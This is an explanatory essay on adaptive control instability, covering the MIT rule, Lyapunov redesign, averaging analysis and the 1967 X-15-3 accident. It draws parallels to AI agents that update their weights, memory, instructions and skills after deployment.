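# What adaptive control instability teaches about AI systems that keep learning after deployment

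## Controllers and AI systems that change themselves while in use

An adaptive controller is a device or program that steers a machine and adjusts its own settings using measurements taken while the machine runs. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to the 1950s, and particularly to autopilots. Fixed settings would have confined a fast aircraft to a small part of its range of flight conditions, so engineers looked for settings that could change during flight. The results were mixed, and Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, wrote that practitioners were right to distrust the technology because several well-regarded methods had become unstable for reasons that were not apparent at first.

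Some AI systems now change after release too, as use alters their weights, stored notes, instructions or tools. The theory of how such changes go wrong is much older and more complete for controllers than for AI systems.

### Feedback, and a second loop around it

Cruise control in a car is a feedback loop. A sensor measures the speed, and the controller compares it with the driver's set speed and moves the throttle in proportion to the gap. This cycle repeats many times a second. Control engineers call the thing under control, here the car, the *plant*. A number inside the controller, called a *parameter*, sets how far the throttle moves for each km/h of gap. If this number is too low, the car takes a minute to recover its speed after a hill. If it is too high, the car surges past the set speed, falls back and surges again.

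When the car tows a caravan, the old parameter is too low for the added weight, and an ordinary cruise control stays sluggish for the whole trip. An adaptive one has an outer loop that changes the parameter. In the classic design, this loop compares the car with a *reference model*, a description of how the car should respond, such as closing nine tenths of any gap to the set speed within ten seconds without overshooting. The *tracking error* is the difference at each moment between the car's actual speed and the speed in the reference model. If the car keeps lagging behind the model, the outer loop raises the parameter. The *adaptation rate* determines how fast the parameter changes for a given error.

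This is direct adaptation, since the error adjusts the controller itself. Indirect adaptation estimates the plant first. The system estimates the car's mass and drag from the throttle positions and the accelerations that followed, then computes the parameter that would suit a car with that mass and drag. *Regret Analysis* (Gibson and Acharya, 2025) describes the early hope that one could treat the current estimates as true and derive the best controller from them at each step. Proving that the resulting loop stays stable turned out to be hard, because the estimates are wrong at the start and the controller is therefore computed for a car that differs from the real one.

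### Bounded signals, small errors and correct parameters

*Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) gives the designer three goals: all signals stay bounded, the tracking error goes to zero, and the parameters reach their true values. People often fail to distinguish these goals. Gibson and Acharya list only the first two as the usual objectives. Leaving out the third makes sense because a controller can do its job perfectly without correct parameters.

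Boundedness is a weak property, since even a car that swings between 95 and 105 km/h forever has bounded signals. Zero tracking error is much better, but it does not imply that the controller has learned an accurate model of the car. Suppose that holding a steady speed $v$ takes a throttle of $av + b$ per cent, with true values $a = 0.2$ and $b = 10$. At 100 km/h the car needs 30%. A controller that has settled on $a = 0.1$ and $b = 20$ also supplies 30%, so as long as the driver stays at 100 km/h, the error is zero and the measurements contain nothing that would correct the wrong values. When the driver slows to 50 km/h, the controller supplies 25% instead of the required 20%, and the car runs too fast.

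The learning algorithm can estimate $a$ and $b$ separately only if the driving varies. Formally, this condition is called persistent excitation, and it is both necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge in the standard learning problem. It conflicts with good driving, because passengers want a steady speed. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum built a theory on that conflict in 1960, called "dual control". As Annaswamy and Fradkov describe it, every action has to both probe the plant and keep it safe, and too much of either interferes with the other.

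Engineers usually prove such properties with a Lyapunov function, a non-negative measure of deviation. If they can show that it never increases, they know that the deviation is bounded without having to calculate the whole motion. For example, if the gap $x$ between actual and set speed halves every second, then $V = x^2$ falls to a quarter of its value every second, so the gap never exceeds its starting size.

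The same method works on learning. Take one unknown number $\theta^*$, an estimate $\theta$ and a known input $x$, and let the error be $e = (\theta - \theta^*)x$. After each measurement, subtract $ex/(m + x^2)$ from the estimate, where $m$ is a positive constant. A little algebra shows that each step multiplies the remaining mistake, $\theta - \theta^*$, by

$$\frac{m}{m + x^2},$$

which is never more than one. So $V = (\theta - \theta^*)^2$ cannot grow. Nobody can compute this $V$, because $\theta^*$ is unknown, but the proof needs only the direction in which it moves.

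Gibson and Acharya give the full version with many parameters. The estimates stay bounded and the squared errors have a finite sum over all time, so the error tends to zero. The proof does not show that the estimates reach the true values, and the one-number case shows why. When $x$ is zero, the factor is exactly one and the error is zero, so a wrong estimate does not change.

Their proof assumes that the inputs $x$ are bounded. This is reasonable for a program that fits a curve to incoming data. In a control loop, however, $x$ is the state of the plant, which depends on what the controller did earlier, so the engineer has to prove that it stays bounded. Proving this is much of the difficulty of adaptive control.

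### Three time scales, and what a theorem can leave out

Anderson separates three time scales in an adaptive system. In cruise control, the closed loop, meaning the plant (the car) and the controller together, responds to a disturbance within seconds. Learning should be slower, perhaps over minutes. The plant itself should change most slowly, as the tank empties or the tyres wear.

If the parameter changes as fast as the car responds, the tracking error reflects both the effect of a bad parameter and the car's unfinished reaction to the previous adjustment, and the outer loop corrects for both. If the plant changes faster than the controller learns, the parameters are always out of date. *Time-scale separation* is the condition that parameters change much more slowly than the system they act on. Raising the adaptation rate to get faster learning reduces this separation.

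Anderson also warned that a system can satisfy a theorem about boundedness and still destroy itself on the way. For example, if the learning rule above starts with an estimate that is off by 2, with $m = 1$ and $x = 10$, the first error is 20. The next error at the same input is about 0.2, and later errors are negligible. This behaviour satisfies the theorem, but if the unit is metres per second, the car has been 72 km/h away from its proper speed.

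Real loops can do worse than this. Gibson and Acharya point out that the results for controllers with a reference model hold for any starting conditions, including those where the plant and controller together are initially unstable. In that case the deviation grows until the parameters have moved far enough to stop it. "Bounded" means only that the deviation has some limit, which may be above the load at which a wing breaks.

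### How AI systems learn after release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, computes its output from billions of numbers called weights. Developers normally set the weights in training and do not change them until the next version. An agent is such a model that can also act, by running programs, editing files or sending messages over many steps. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) lists four parts of an agent that can evolve after release, namely the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. A workflow mostly consists of written instructions or code, so these changes fall into three kinds: retraining the weights, editing memory or instructions, and making tools. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as part of learning only if it shapes what the agent does later, so a log file that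 the agent never uses again does not count.

Retraining on live data is the practice most similar to adaptive control, because measured results change numbers inside the system. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains its coding model, Composer, on data from current users. It tests each new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. A full cycle takes about five hours, so people can use several versions in a day.

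Deployed AI systems that keep updating their own weights seem to be rare, though the evidence is indirect and a year old. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents and found that 14 used off-the-shelf models without tuning their weights. The other six had extra training of some kind, but most of it was presumably done once rather than continuously. Teams in the study complained that tuned weights need costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) add in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* that retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and that training on a handful of recent interactions is known to erode its general abilities.

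Their alternative is to leave the weights frozen and change what they call the harness, everything around the model: the standing instructions, the accumulated memory, the library of skills and the code that ties them together. After each task, an update procedure produces the next harness from the current one and the record of past tasks. In control terms the harness is the parameter, though it consists of text and code and has no obvious counterpart to the distance $\theta - \theta^*$. Each change needs few resources and takes effect at once. That is convenient for users but leaves very little time-scale separation, since an agent that rewrites its notes after every task learns about as fast as it acts.

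Memory is by far the most common of the three routes. A background process in ChatGPT condenses past conversations into stored notes, and in June 2026 OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a new version designed for "hundreds of millions of users" over several years. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that it would reach free accounts as well. Most of what ChatGPT learns this way is modest, such as a user's preferences and current projects. For agents that do longer tasks, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled process that reads past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and edits the agent's memory. The customer chooses whether the edits take effect automatically or need a person's approval. The process launched in May as a research preview and was not yet a standard feature.

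Instruction files are easier to count because many of them are public. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) covers 22,854 popular and active projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, checked in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a file of standing instructions for coding agents, and 81.8% of the instruction sets had changed since they were created. An agent's signature appeared on 24.5% of the recorded edits. That figure is only a rough guide to how often agents write their own instructions, because some tools leave no signature and a signature does not show which words the agent wrote.

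Tools are the hardest to judge. They usually take the form of a *skill*, a folder of written instructions and sometimes programs, which an agent loads when a task calls for it. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 296,051 candidate skill files on GitHub and studied the history of 84,200 of them. But the study did not select skills by who wrote them, and a skill written by a programmer is not a case of an AI system learning. Most of the skills also received little maintenance, even though the study kept only files with more than three recorded changes. There is some evidence that agents are not yet good at writing skills on their own. In a test in *SkillAlchemy* (2026), models wrote skills without access to the web, and agents using those skills scored 1.4 percentage points lower on average than agents with no skills.

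### The same rule in both fields

Controllers and learning machines resemble each other partly because they began with the same formula. In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a rule for adjusting a controller parameter $\theta$ from the tracking error $e$:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -k\, e\, \frac{\partial e}{\partial \theta}.$$

The right-hand side is the negative slope of half the squared error, multiplied by a constant $k$. The parameter therefore moves in the direction that would shrink the squared error fastest, which is why the method is called gradient descent. The constant $k$ is the adaptation rate, called the learning rate or step size in machine learning.

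By 1960 Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff had used gradient descent to train a machine that sorted patterns into classes. Gibson and Acharya credit their publication with starting machine learning, and the other with starting model reference adaptive control. Widrow saw the connection and in 1964 published "Pattern Recognition and Adaptive Control". Neither group had a formula for the right parameters, and both received their data one noisy measurement at a time. Under those conditions, gradient descent needs only the current error and some idea of whether raising each parameter increases or decreases it.

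The two fields then came to judge the method by different standards. Researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning in which data arrives as a stream, measure *regret*, which is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight. For a broad class of problems, gradient descent with a learning rate that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ keeps regret after $T$ steps to at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret per step goes to zero. A shrinking rate works poorly for a car that may start towing a caravan next week, because by then the controller will have almost stopped learning. The rule in Gibson and Acharya's proof instead scales its steps to the size of the inputs and never switches off.

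The regret proof also assumes that parameters and slopes stay within limits. Gibson and Acharya call that assumption a "non starter" for a control engineer, whose proof has to show that they do. Whitaker's formula, which engineers came to call the MIT rule, had no such proof, and it could make a stable aircraft unstable.

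## The MIT rule: a gradient method that becomes unstable

Whitaker's group devised the MIT rule for fast aircraft, whose autopilot settings had to vary widely. *Model reference adaptive control system* (Kezer, Osburn and Whitaker, 1965), a patent filed in 1962, gives figures for a supersonic transport. Over five flight conditions, from landing to cruise at Mach 3.5, the system set a single autopilot gain to values between 0.138 and 2.53.

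The US Air Force wanted such systems soon. At a two-day meeting in January 1959, engineers presented several competing designs and flight tests (Gregory, 1959, *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium*). The MIT system was due to fly on an F-101A fighter from the summer of 1961. Åström (2020), in the lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, calls this period "the brave era", when engineers built, simulated and flew new ideas without analysing whether the systems would stay stable.

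### Deriving the rule

*Dynamics of Adaptive Control* (Mareels, 1986) analyses a version in which the engineers know roughly how the aircraft's response unfolds over time but not how strong it is. They write the plant as $k_p Z_p(s)$, where $k_p > 0$ is the unknown strength and $Z_p(s)$ is a *transfer function*, shorthand for a differential equation in which $s$ stands for differentiation. For example, $Z_p = 1/(s^2 + as + b)$ means the output $y$ follows the input $u$ according to $y'' + ay' + by = u$, the equation of a weight on a spring with friction $a$ and stiffness $b$. With $s = i\omega$, the same expression gives the amplification and delay of a sine wave at $\omega$ radians per second.

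The controller multiplies the pilot's command $r$ by an adjustable gain $k_c$, so the plant's output is $y_p = k_p k_c Z_p r$. The reference model's output is $y_m = k_m Z_m r$. If the transfer functions $Z_p$ and $Z_m$ are equal, the right gain is $k_c = k_m / k_p$.

Whitaker's formula moves the gain against the slope of the squared error, where the error is $e = y_p - y_m$. To use it, the controller needs to know how $e$ changes with $k_c$. For a constant $k_c$ the answer is $k_p Z_p r$, which the controller cannot compute, because it contains the unknown plant. But if $Z_p$ is close to $Z_m$, this signal is nearly the model's output multiplied by $k_p/k_m$. That ratio is a positive constant, so the designer can absorb it into the adaptation rate, here called $g$. The result is

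$$\frac{dk_c}{dt} = -g\, e\, y_m.$$

If the plant's output is too high while the model's output is positive, the gain falls. The rule needs one multiplication and no test signals, which made it attractive for the analogue hardware of the time.

The derivation treats $k_c$ as constant, although the rule keeps changing it, and substitutes the model for the plant. Kezer and colleagues knew about both shortcuts. They wrote that their equations contain errors that grow with the parameters' rate of change, and that adjustment goes in the right direction on balance as long as the model's output is within 90 degrees (a quarter of a cycle) in phase of the system's output. Their evidence that the shortcuts were harmless came from trials of the system, some of which started from settings that made the aircraft unstable. The aircraft recovered, and the adaptation was almost complete after one roll command.

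### A larger command is enough to destabilise the loop

Suppose the pilot holds a constant command $R$, and the model is scaled so that its output settles at $k_m R$. The gain now affects the plant's output and the output affects the gain, which makes the learning process a feedback loop of its own. Deviations in this loop behave like $e^{st}$, where $s$ is a solution of

$$s + g\,k_m k_p R^2 Z_p(s) = 0.$$

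If a solution has a positive real part, the deviations grow. For $Z_p = 1/(s^2+as+b)$ the equation becomes the cubic $s^3 + as^2 + bs + g\,k_m k_p R^2 = 0$, and the standard test for cubics says that the loop is unstable when

$$g\,k_m k_p R^2 > ab.$$

With every constant set to 1, a command of 0.9 gives 0.81 on the left, which is below 1, and the oscillation shrinks by about 30% each cycle. A command of 1.1 gives 1.21, and the oscillation grows by about a third each cycle. The model is exact in both cases and the adaptation rate is the same. The plant is stable on its own, so a designer who tested only with commands up to 0.9 would have had no reason to worry.

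The command appears squared because a larger command increases both $y_m$ and the error that a given mistake in the gain produces, and the rule multiplies the two. Dividing the update by $m + y_m^2$, much as the rule in Gibson and Acharya's proof does, removes this effect. With $m = 1$, the quantity 1.21 in the example becomes $R^2/(1+R^2)$, which stays below 1 for any constant command.

The growth comes from delay. The gain is the sum of past corrections, and summing delays an oscillation by a quarter of a cycle. At the frequency $\sqrt{b}$, the plant delays it by another quarter. A correction therefore comes back half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and adds to the error it should have removed. Each trip round the loop multiplies the correction's size by $g\,k_m k_p R^2/(ab)$, so the threshold is where this factor equals one.

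A plant that never delays a signal by more than a quarter of a cycle avoids this problem. The simplest example is $1/(s+1)$, whose output lags its input. Mareels shows that the problem returns, at a high enough adaptation rate or a large enough command, for any plant whose transfer function has at least two more powers of $s$ in the denominator than in the numerator. An actuator that moves a heavy body is one such plant.

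### Commands that oscillate

Even with the simplest plant, the loop can become unstable when the command varies. Mareels took the plant $a/(s+a)$, gave the controller an exact model of it, and used the command $\cos \omega t$. This loop would be stable at any adaptation rate if the command were constant, but numerical calculation showed that, with the oscillating command, the highest adaptation rate that keeps the loop stable falls sharply when $\omega$ is near $a$, the frequency at which the plant's output begins to follow its input poorly.

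The boundary between stable and unstable combinations of rate and frequency is jagged, much like the one for the Mathieu equation, known since 1868, which describes an oscillator whose stiffness varies periodically. A child uses the same effect to pump a swing by crouching and standing at the right moments. In the adaptive loop, the command varies the strength of the correction, and at some frequencies this makes the oscillation grow. Mareels had to find the boundary by computer because there was no useful formula, even for this tiny system.

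Anderson shows that with an exact model, a sinusoidal command causes instability only above some threshold adaptation rate, so a designer can prevent it by turning the rate down. With a mismatched model, this doesn't work at high frequencies, where the rule is unstable at any adaptation rate.

### Averaging, and why slow learning can still go the wrong way

*Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1989) describes averaging, a method for understanding this result. If $g$ is small, the gain hardly changes during one cycle of the command, so one can treat it as constant, calculate the average correction over the cycle, and use that in place of the rapidly varying correction. A second-order plant with four unknown parameters can lead to ten coupled equations, and averaging reduces these to four, one for each parameter.

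For the MIT rule the averaged equation is

$$\frac{dk_c}{dt} = -g\,(\alpha k_c - \beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the average of $y_m^2$ and $\alpha$ is the average of $y_m$ times the output that the plant would have with a gain of 1. If $\alpha$ is positive, the gain approaches $\beta/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is negative, the gain moves away from that value, faster and faster. Mareels proves that the original rule behaves in the same way for every $g$ below some limit. The adaptation rate multiplies the whole right-hand side, so it determines how quickly the gain moves but has no influence on whether it converges.

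Suppose the model is the plant plus one second of extra delay, and the command is a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ radians per second. The plant and model outputs are then $\omega$ radians out of step, and the average of their product is proportional to $\cos \omega$. This average is negative for $\omega$ between $\pi/2$ and $3\pi/2$, which corresponds to commands that repeat every 1.3 to 4 seconds. When the command repeats every two seconds, the outputs are exactly opposite, so the rule raises the gain whenever it should lower it.

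In one example, the plant is $1/(s+1)$ with $k_p = k_m = 1$, and a command of size 1 repeats every two seconds. With $g = 0.1$, a gain that starts at the correct value of 1 reaches about 3 after two and a half minutes and 7 after five. With $g = 0.01$, the same growth takes ten times as long, so a short test at this rate would probably look fine.

Real commands contain many frequencies. Each adds a term to $\alpha$ that is positive or negative according to the phase difference, and stability depends on their sum. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, proved a condition of this kind for a wide range of adaptive schemes. They found that slow instability can occur at arbitrarily low adaptation rates, even with persistent excitation. Varied signals help only if enough of their energy lies at frequencies where the average has the right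 sign. A designer who knows roughly where the bad frequencies are can filter them out before they reach the update rule. For adaptive control loops, the result is local because it assumes that signals stay close to a well-behaved solution.

The MIT rule can also converge to the wrong gain. In an example from Åström, the model is $1/(s+1)$, but the plant has an additional lag of a sixteenth of a second. The true gain is 1, and for a command at 3.9 radians per second the rule settles at 1.059. Mareels proves that the rule generally settles above the gain with the smallest mean squared error, although Åström describes the two as equal. The example supports Mareels, because the gain with the smallest mean squared error is exactly 1. A 6% error would be tolerable in many applications.

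### Choosing the rule from a Lyapunov function

The instability was known by the mid-1960s. In *Liapunov redesign of model reference adaptive control systems*, Parks (1966) attributed the MIT rule's popularity to its being ready-made and noted that even simple systems could become unstable for certain inputs. Extending results that Butchart and Shackcloth had presented the year before, he proposed that the designer first choose a Lyapunov function and then look for an update rule that prevents it from growing, rather than choose a plausible update rule and hope for stability.

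The plant $1/(s+1)$ is enough to show how this works. The error then obeys

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -e + (k_p k_c - k_m)\,r.$$

Take as the measure of deviation

$$V = e^2 + \frac{(k_p k_c - k_m)^2}{g\,k_p},$$

which combines the error in the output with the mistake in the gain. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -2e^2 + 2\,(k_p k_c - k_m)\left(e r + \frac{1}{g}\frac{dk_c}{dt}\right).$$

The second term is the dangerous one, because nobody knows the sign of $k_p k_c - k_m$. The designer can make it vanish by choosing

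$$\frac{dk_c}{dt} = -g\, e\, r.$$

Now $dV/dt = -2e^2$, so $V$ never increases. If the command is bounded, the error goes to zero, whatever the command's frequency and however high the adaptation rate. This rule differs from the MIT rule only in multiplying the error by the command $r$ instead of the model's output $y_m$.

Under this guarantee, larger commands cannot make the loop unstable, but they still make it more oscillatory, as Lindorff and Carroll (1972) point out in *Survey of Adaptive Control Using Liapunov Design*. The proof also assumes that the designer knows the sign of $k_p$, because with the wrong sign every correction would go the wrong way.

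The most demanding assumption limits how far the plant's output can lag behind its input. For higher-order plants, the Lyapunov argument usually produces a rule that needs derivatives of the error as well as the error, and differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise. Parks used a result of Rudolf Kalman's to show that the error alone is enough if the plant's transfer function is *positive real*. For a stable plant, this means that the real part of $Z_p(i\omega)$ is never negative, so the output is within a quarter of a cycle of the input at every frequency. The plant $1/(s+1)$ meets this condition, but $1/(s^2+s+1)$ does not, because its output lags by more than a quarter of a cycle above one radian per second. No plant with a pure delay meets it either.

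Switching to the Lyapunov rule may not help with these plants. With a constant command, $y_m$ settles at $k_m r$, and the two rules then differ only by a constant factor. In the earlier example with every constant equal to 1, a command of 1.1 therefore destabilises the Lyapunov rule too, unless it also uses the rate of change of the error.

The Lyapunov rule can even perform worse than the MIT rule when the command oscillates. Mareels compared the two on a plant with a one-second delay, $e^{-s}/(s+1)$, using an exact model and the command $\cos 2t$. The MIT rule performed very well because the model's output had the same delay as the plant's. The Lyapunov rule was unstable because it multiplied the error by the command, which was almost half a cycle ahead of the plant's output. When only the model contained the delay, the Lyapunov rule remained stable, but its tracking was unacceptable.

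The Lyapunov rule's guarantee disappears abruptly on Åström's plant with the small neglected lag. At 3.9 radians per second, the MIT rule settles at 1.059 and the Lyapunov rule at 21.5. At 4.1 radians per second, the MIT rule settles at 1.066, but the Lyapunov rule has no stable value. Åström concluded that with unmodelled dynamics, the Lyapunov rule works for far fewer inputs than the MIT rule it was meant to replace.

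The positive-real condition is risky to rely on, because two plants can respond almost identically at every frequency an engineer cares about even when only one of them is positive real. The general stability proofs of 1979 and 1980 covered many more kinds of plant, but they still required the plant to have the form the designer assumed. Rohrs and colleagues soon challenged that requirement with experiments.

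### When the learning loop fails

Each of these loops becomes unstable when its corrections are strong enough and late enough to add to the error. This can happen when learning is too fast, signals are too large or feedback arrives too late. Speed and signal size are interchangeable to some extent. In the constant-command example, doubling the command has the same effect as quadrupling the adaptation rate, and the designer can compensate for either by lowering $g$. A lower $g$ also makes some delay tolerable. But if the averaged correction has the wrong sign, lowering $g$ only postpones the failure, and the designer has to change the signals, the model or the rule.

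Some precautions reduce stability by adding delay. Mareels examined versions of the MIT rule that average the correction over the recent past instead of acting on the latest value. These versions have smaller stability margins than the original. With a constant command, the plant $1/(s+1)$ remains stable at any adaptation rate under the plain rule. If the correction passes through a fading memory with a time constant of one second, the same plant becomes unstable once $g\,k_m k_p R^2$ exceeds 2.

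## The loss of the X-15-3 in 1967

Honeywell's MH-96 autopilot adjusted a gain according to how close the control loop was to oscillating, whereas the MIT rule uses the tracking error. The autopilot flew on the X-15-3, the third of three rocket planes that NASA and the US Air Force used for research at up to 6.7 times the speed of sound. On its 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

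### A gain on the edge of oscillation

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15's rocket engine could take it above 350,000 feet (107 km), where there is almost no air. The aircraft then fell back and glided to a landing about twelve minutes after release. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that dynamic pressure, the pressure that oncoming air exerts on a moving aircraft, ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. One degree of tail deflection therefore had almost no effect at the top of a flight and a large effect lower down.

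Call this effectiveness $L$ and the controller's gain $K$. To a first approximation, stability depends on the product $KL$, the total strength of the loop. At some value $c$ the loop starts to oscillate, so the critical gain is

$$K_{\text{crit}} = \frac{c}{L}.$$

If thin air reduces $L$ to a tenth, the gain can rise tenfold and the aircraft will respond to the stick as before. A designer could set $K$ from measurements of speed and air pressure, but would have to know $L$ accurately beforehand. The MH-96 instead found the critical gain by raising $K$ until an oscillation appeared.

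Thompson and Welsh explain the mechanism in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A filter passed only signals near the frequency at which the loop oscillated when its gain was critical. A circuit converted the filtered signal into a voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference. A motor raised the gain if the oscillation was too small and lowered the gain if it was too large. This produced a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation of constant size. The designers placed its frequency above that of the aircraft's natural motion and below the structure's lowest vibration frequency.

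The MH-96 had a reference model, which described how fast the aircraft should rotate after a stick movement. But it used the tracking error only to move the tail surfaces, not to set the gain.

The system worked well for most of its service life. After seven acceptance flights, nine pilots used it on 58 more, and in all that time only two persistent failures affected its performance, one of which the pilot noticed. Its advantage was clearest on re-entry, when the high gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened. In the simulator, it made the aircraft acceptable to fly even with aerodynamic properties that no pilot could have managed unaided. In denser air, however, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain systems in the other two X-15s, and Thompson and Welsh doubted that even an aircraft this fast needed adaptive control.

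NASA also found that the gain was away from its critical value most of the time. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements all contain some energy at the filter's frequency, so the gain changer lowered the gain as it would for a real oscillation. At other times the gain was too high because the mechanical linkages had some slack. Small movements did not close the loop, so no oscillation could form until a disturbance took up the slack. During re-entry the gain therefore stayed at its maximum for a while after it should have begun to fall. Pilots seldom noticed when the gain was too low or too high.

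### Saturation, and a warning in 1965

An exception came on 13 January 1965, when the pilot held a steady 4 g at more than five times the speed of sound without moving the stick (Thompson, 2000, *Flight Research*). Nothing disturbed the control loop, so the gain drifted to its maximum. The next stick movement set the tail surfaces swinging 10 degrees each way, and the aircraft was out of control in pitch and roll until the gain came down.

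Two limits contributed to this behaviour. The first was that the electronics could carry signals only up to a certain size. Suppose the limit is 5 units and a steady signal of 10 arrives with an added oscillation of 1 unit either way. The input moves between 9 and 11 while the output stays at 5, so the filter detects no oscillation. The gain changer then raises the gain, although the loop may already be unstable. Thompson and Welsh give this as the reason gains could climb past the critical value in flight. Pilots could cause it unintentionally, because a mechanical linkage also connected the stick to the tail and allowed commands larger than the electronics could handle.

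The second limit was the speed of the tail surfaces, which could turn no faster than 26 degrees per second. When the commanded position changes faster than that, the surface moves at constant speed, falls behind, and reverses only when the command has returned to the surface's position. If the surface swings 10 degrees each way at full speed, a complete cycle takes $4 \times 10/26$, or about 1.5 seconds. If the command is a sine wave of the same period that swings 15 degrees each way, the surface reverses about 0.2 seconds late, more than an eighth of a cycle. A larger command increases the delay. This kind of delay makes corrections add to the error, as it does with the MIT rule.

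The X-15 used the same two tail surfaces to control pitch and roll. Once the pitch oscillation was driving them at their maximum speed, they had no speed left to control roll.

At first, engineers could not reproduce the episode on their ground simulator. Thompson explains that the simulator's hydraulics differed from the aircraft's, so the control surfaces did not reach their speed limit, and that its electronics were so noisy that the gain never stayed at the maximum. When the engineers forced the gain to stay at its maximum, the oscillation appeared. They found that a pilot could stop it by turning the gain down by hand, and they continued to fly the system unmodified.

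Decades later, NASA engineers analysed the oscillation with *describing functions*, a method from the early twentieth century. It replaces a saturated component with an ordinary one whose strength and delay depend on the size of the oscillation. In the example above, the surface acts as if it had a little over half its normal strength and an extra delay of an eighth of a cycle. Jeb Orr, who worked on the analysis, thought designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem.

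### The flight of 15 November 1967

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) gives a timeline of the flight to the second. The X-15-3 left the B-52 at 10:30:07 with everything working. A minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the electric motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The experiment had flown before at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for thin air. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

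The noise affected the autopilot mainly by lowering its gains, because some of it passed through the filter. At lower altitudes, this would hardly have mattered. But the MH-96 also used its average gain to control the small rockets that steer the aircraft where the air is too thin for the tail to work, turning them on above 90% of the maximum gain and off below 60%. The noise therefore left Adams without automatic rocket control for most of the time above the atmosphere, and no instrument indicated this. According to Thompson and Welsh, the rockets happened to come back on each time he was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded and he had little reason to suspect a problem with them.

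Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 Adams rocked the wings for an experiment. He exceeded the planned bank angles, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. At 10:33:05 he changed to a second stick that worked the rockets directly. He then apparently misread his main attitude display, which had two modes, and turned the nose further from the flight path. The ground controllers had seen erratic data and heard him report malfunction lights, but at 10:33:25 they told him he was in "real good shape". By the time the aircraft had descended to 240,000 feet, it was flying sideways. At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin.

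Adams's commands and the rapid rotation were now large enough to mask the signals that normally lowered the gains, and all the gains rose to maximum. About ten seconds into the spin, the fast rotation tripped a circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope, and the circuit disconnected the yaw damping, again without alerting the pilot. Adams still came out of the spin after three turns, at about 120,000 feet, in an upside-down dive at 45 degrees.

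The gain needed to fall as the air quickly thickened, but it did not fall as it normally would have. At 10:34:37, seven seconds after the recovery, the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth over a total range of 20 degrees at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Adams had lost effective control in both pitch and roll. The surfaces pitched the aircraft up and down until the forces exceeded what its structure could bear, and it began to break up at 10:34:54, after about eleven cycles.

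The gain changer made opposite errors during the same flight. Above the atmosphere, it treated noise as an oscillation, which left the gain too low to keep the rockets on. In the spin, saturation masked the signal and the gain went too high.

### Where the accounts place the cause

Control theorists, including Dydek (2007) in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, have used the crash as a warning about adaptive controllers that nobody had proved stable. Thompson and Welsh, who wrote soon after the accident, were more careful. They pointed out that faster actuators, separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or a purely electric stick could each have prevented the final oscillation. But they thought "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

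In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky trace the loss to a sudden change in the aircraft that the MH-96's design could not handle. They simulated the aircraft and its controller, modeling the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated X-15 drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the gain system showed a limit cycle.

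They then replaced the MH-96 with a controller based on a Lyapunov function. It computes $e_\Delta$, the part of the tracking error $e$ that arises because the actuators have reached their limits, and learns only from the rest, $e - e_\Delta$. This is sensible because an error caused by a saturated actuator does not show that the parameters are wrong. The new controller completed the same mission with the same fault. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) presents a design of this type that also schedules its gains by flight condition. The earlier paper concludes that with modern controllers every one of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

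That conclusion goes well beyond the simulation. The paper describes the flight recordings as unavailable and relies on the radio transcript for the order of events, although Thompson and Welsh had already published a recorded time history. They concluded from it that the electrical fault affected the control system mainly by changing its gains, which is different from one tail surface losing most of its force. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, whereas Adams did, so the simulated limit cycle arose in a different situation from the real one. The actuator model limits the angle of the surfaces to 30 degrees either way but has no stated limit on their speed, which is the limit the real surfaces had reached. The new design may well be better than the MH-96, but these simulations do not establish that it would have saved this flight.

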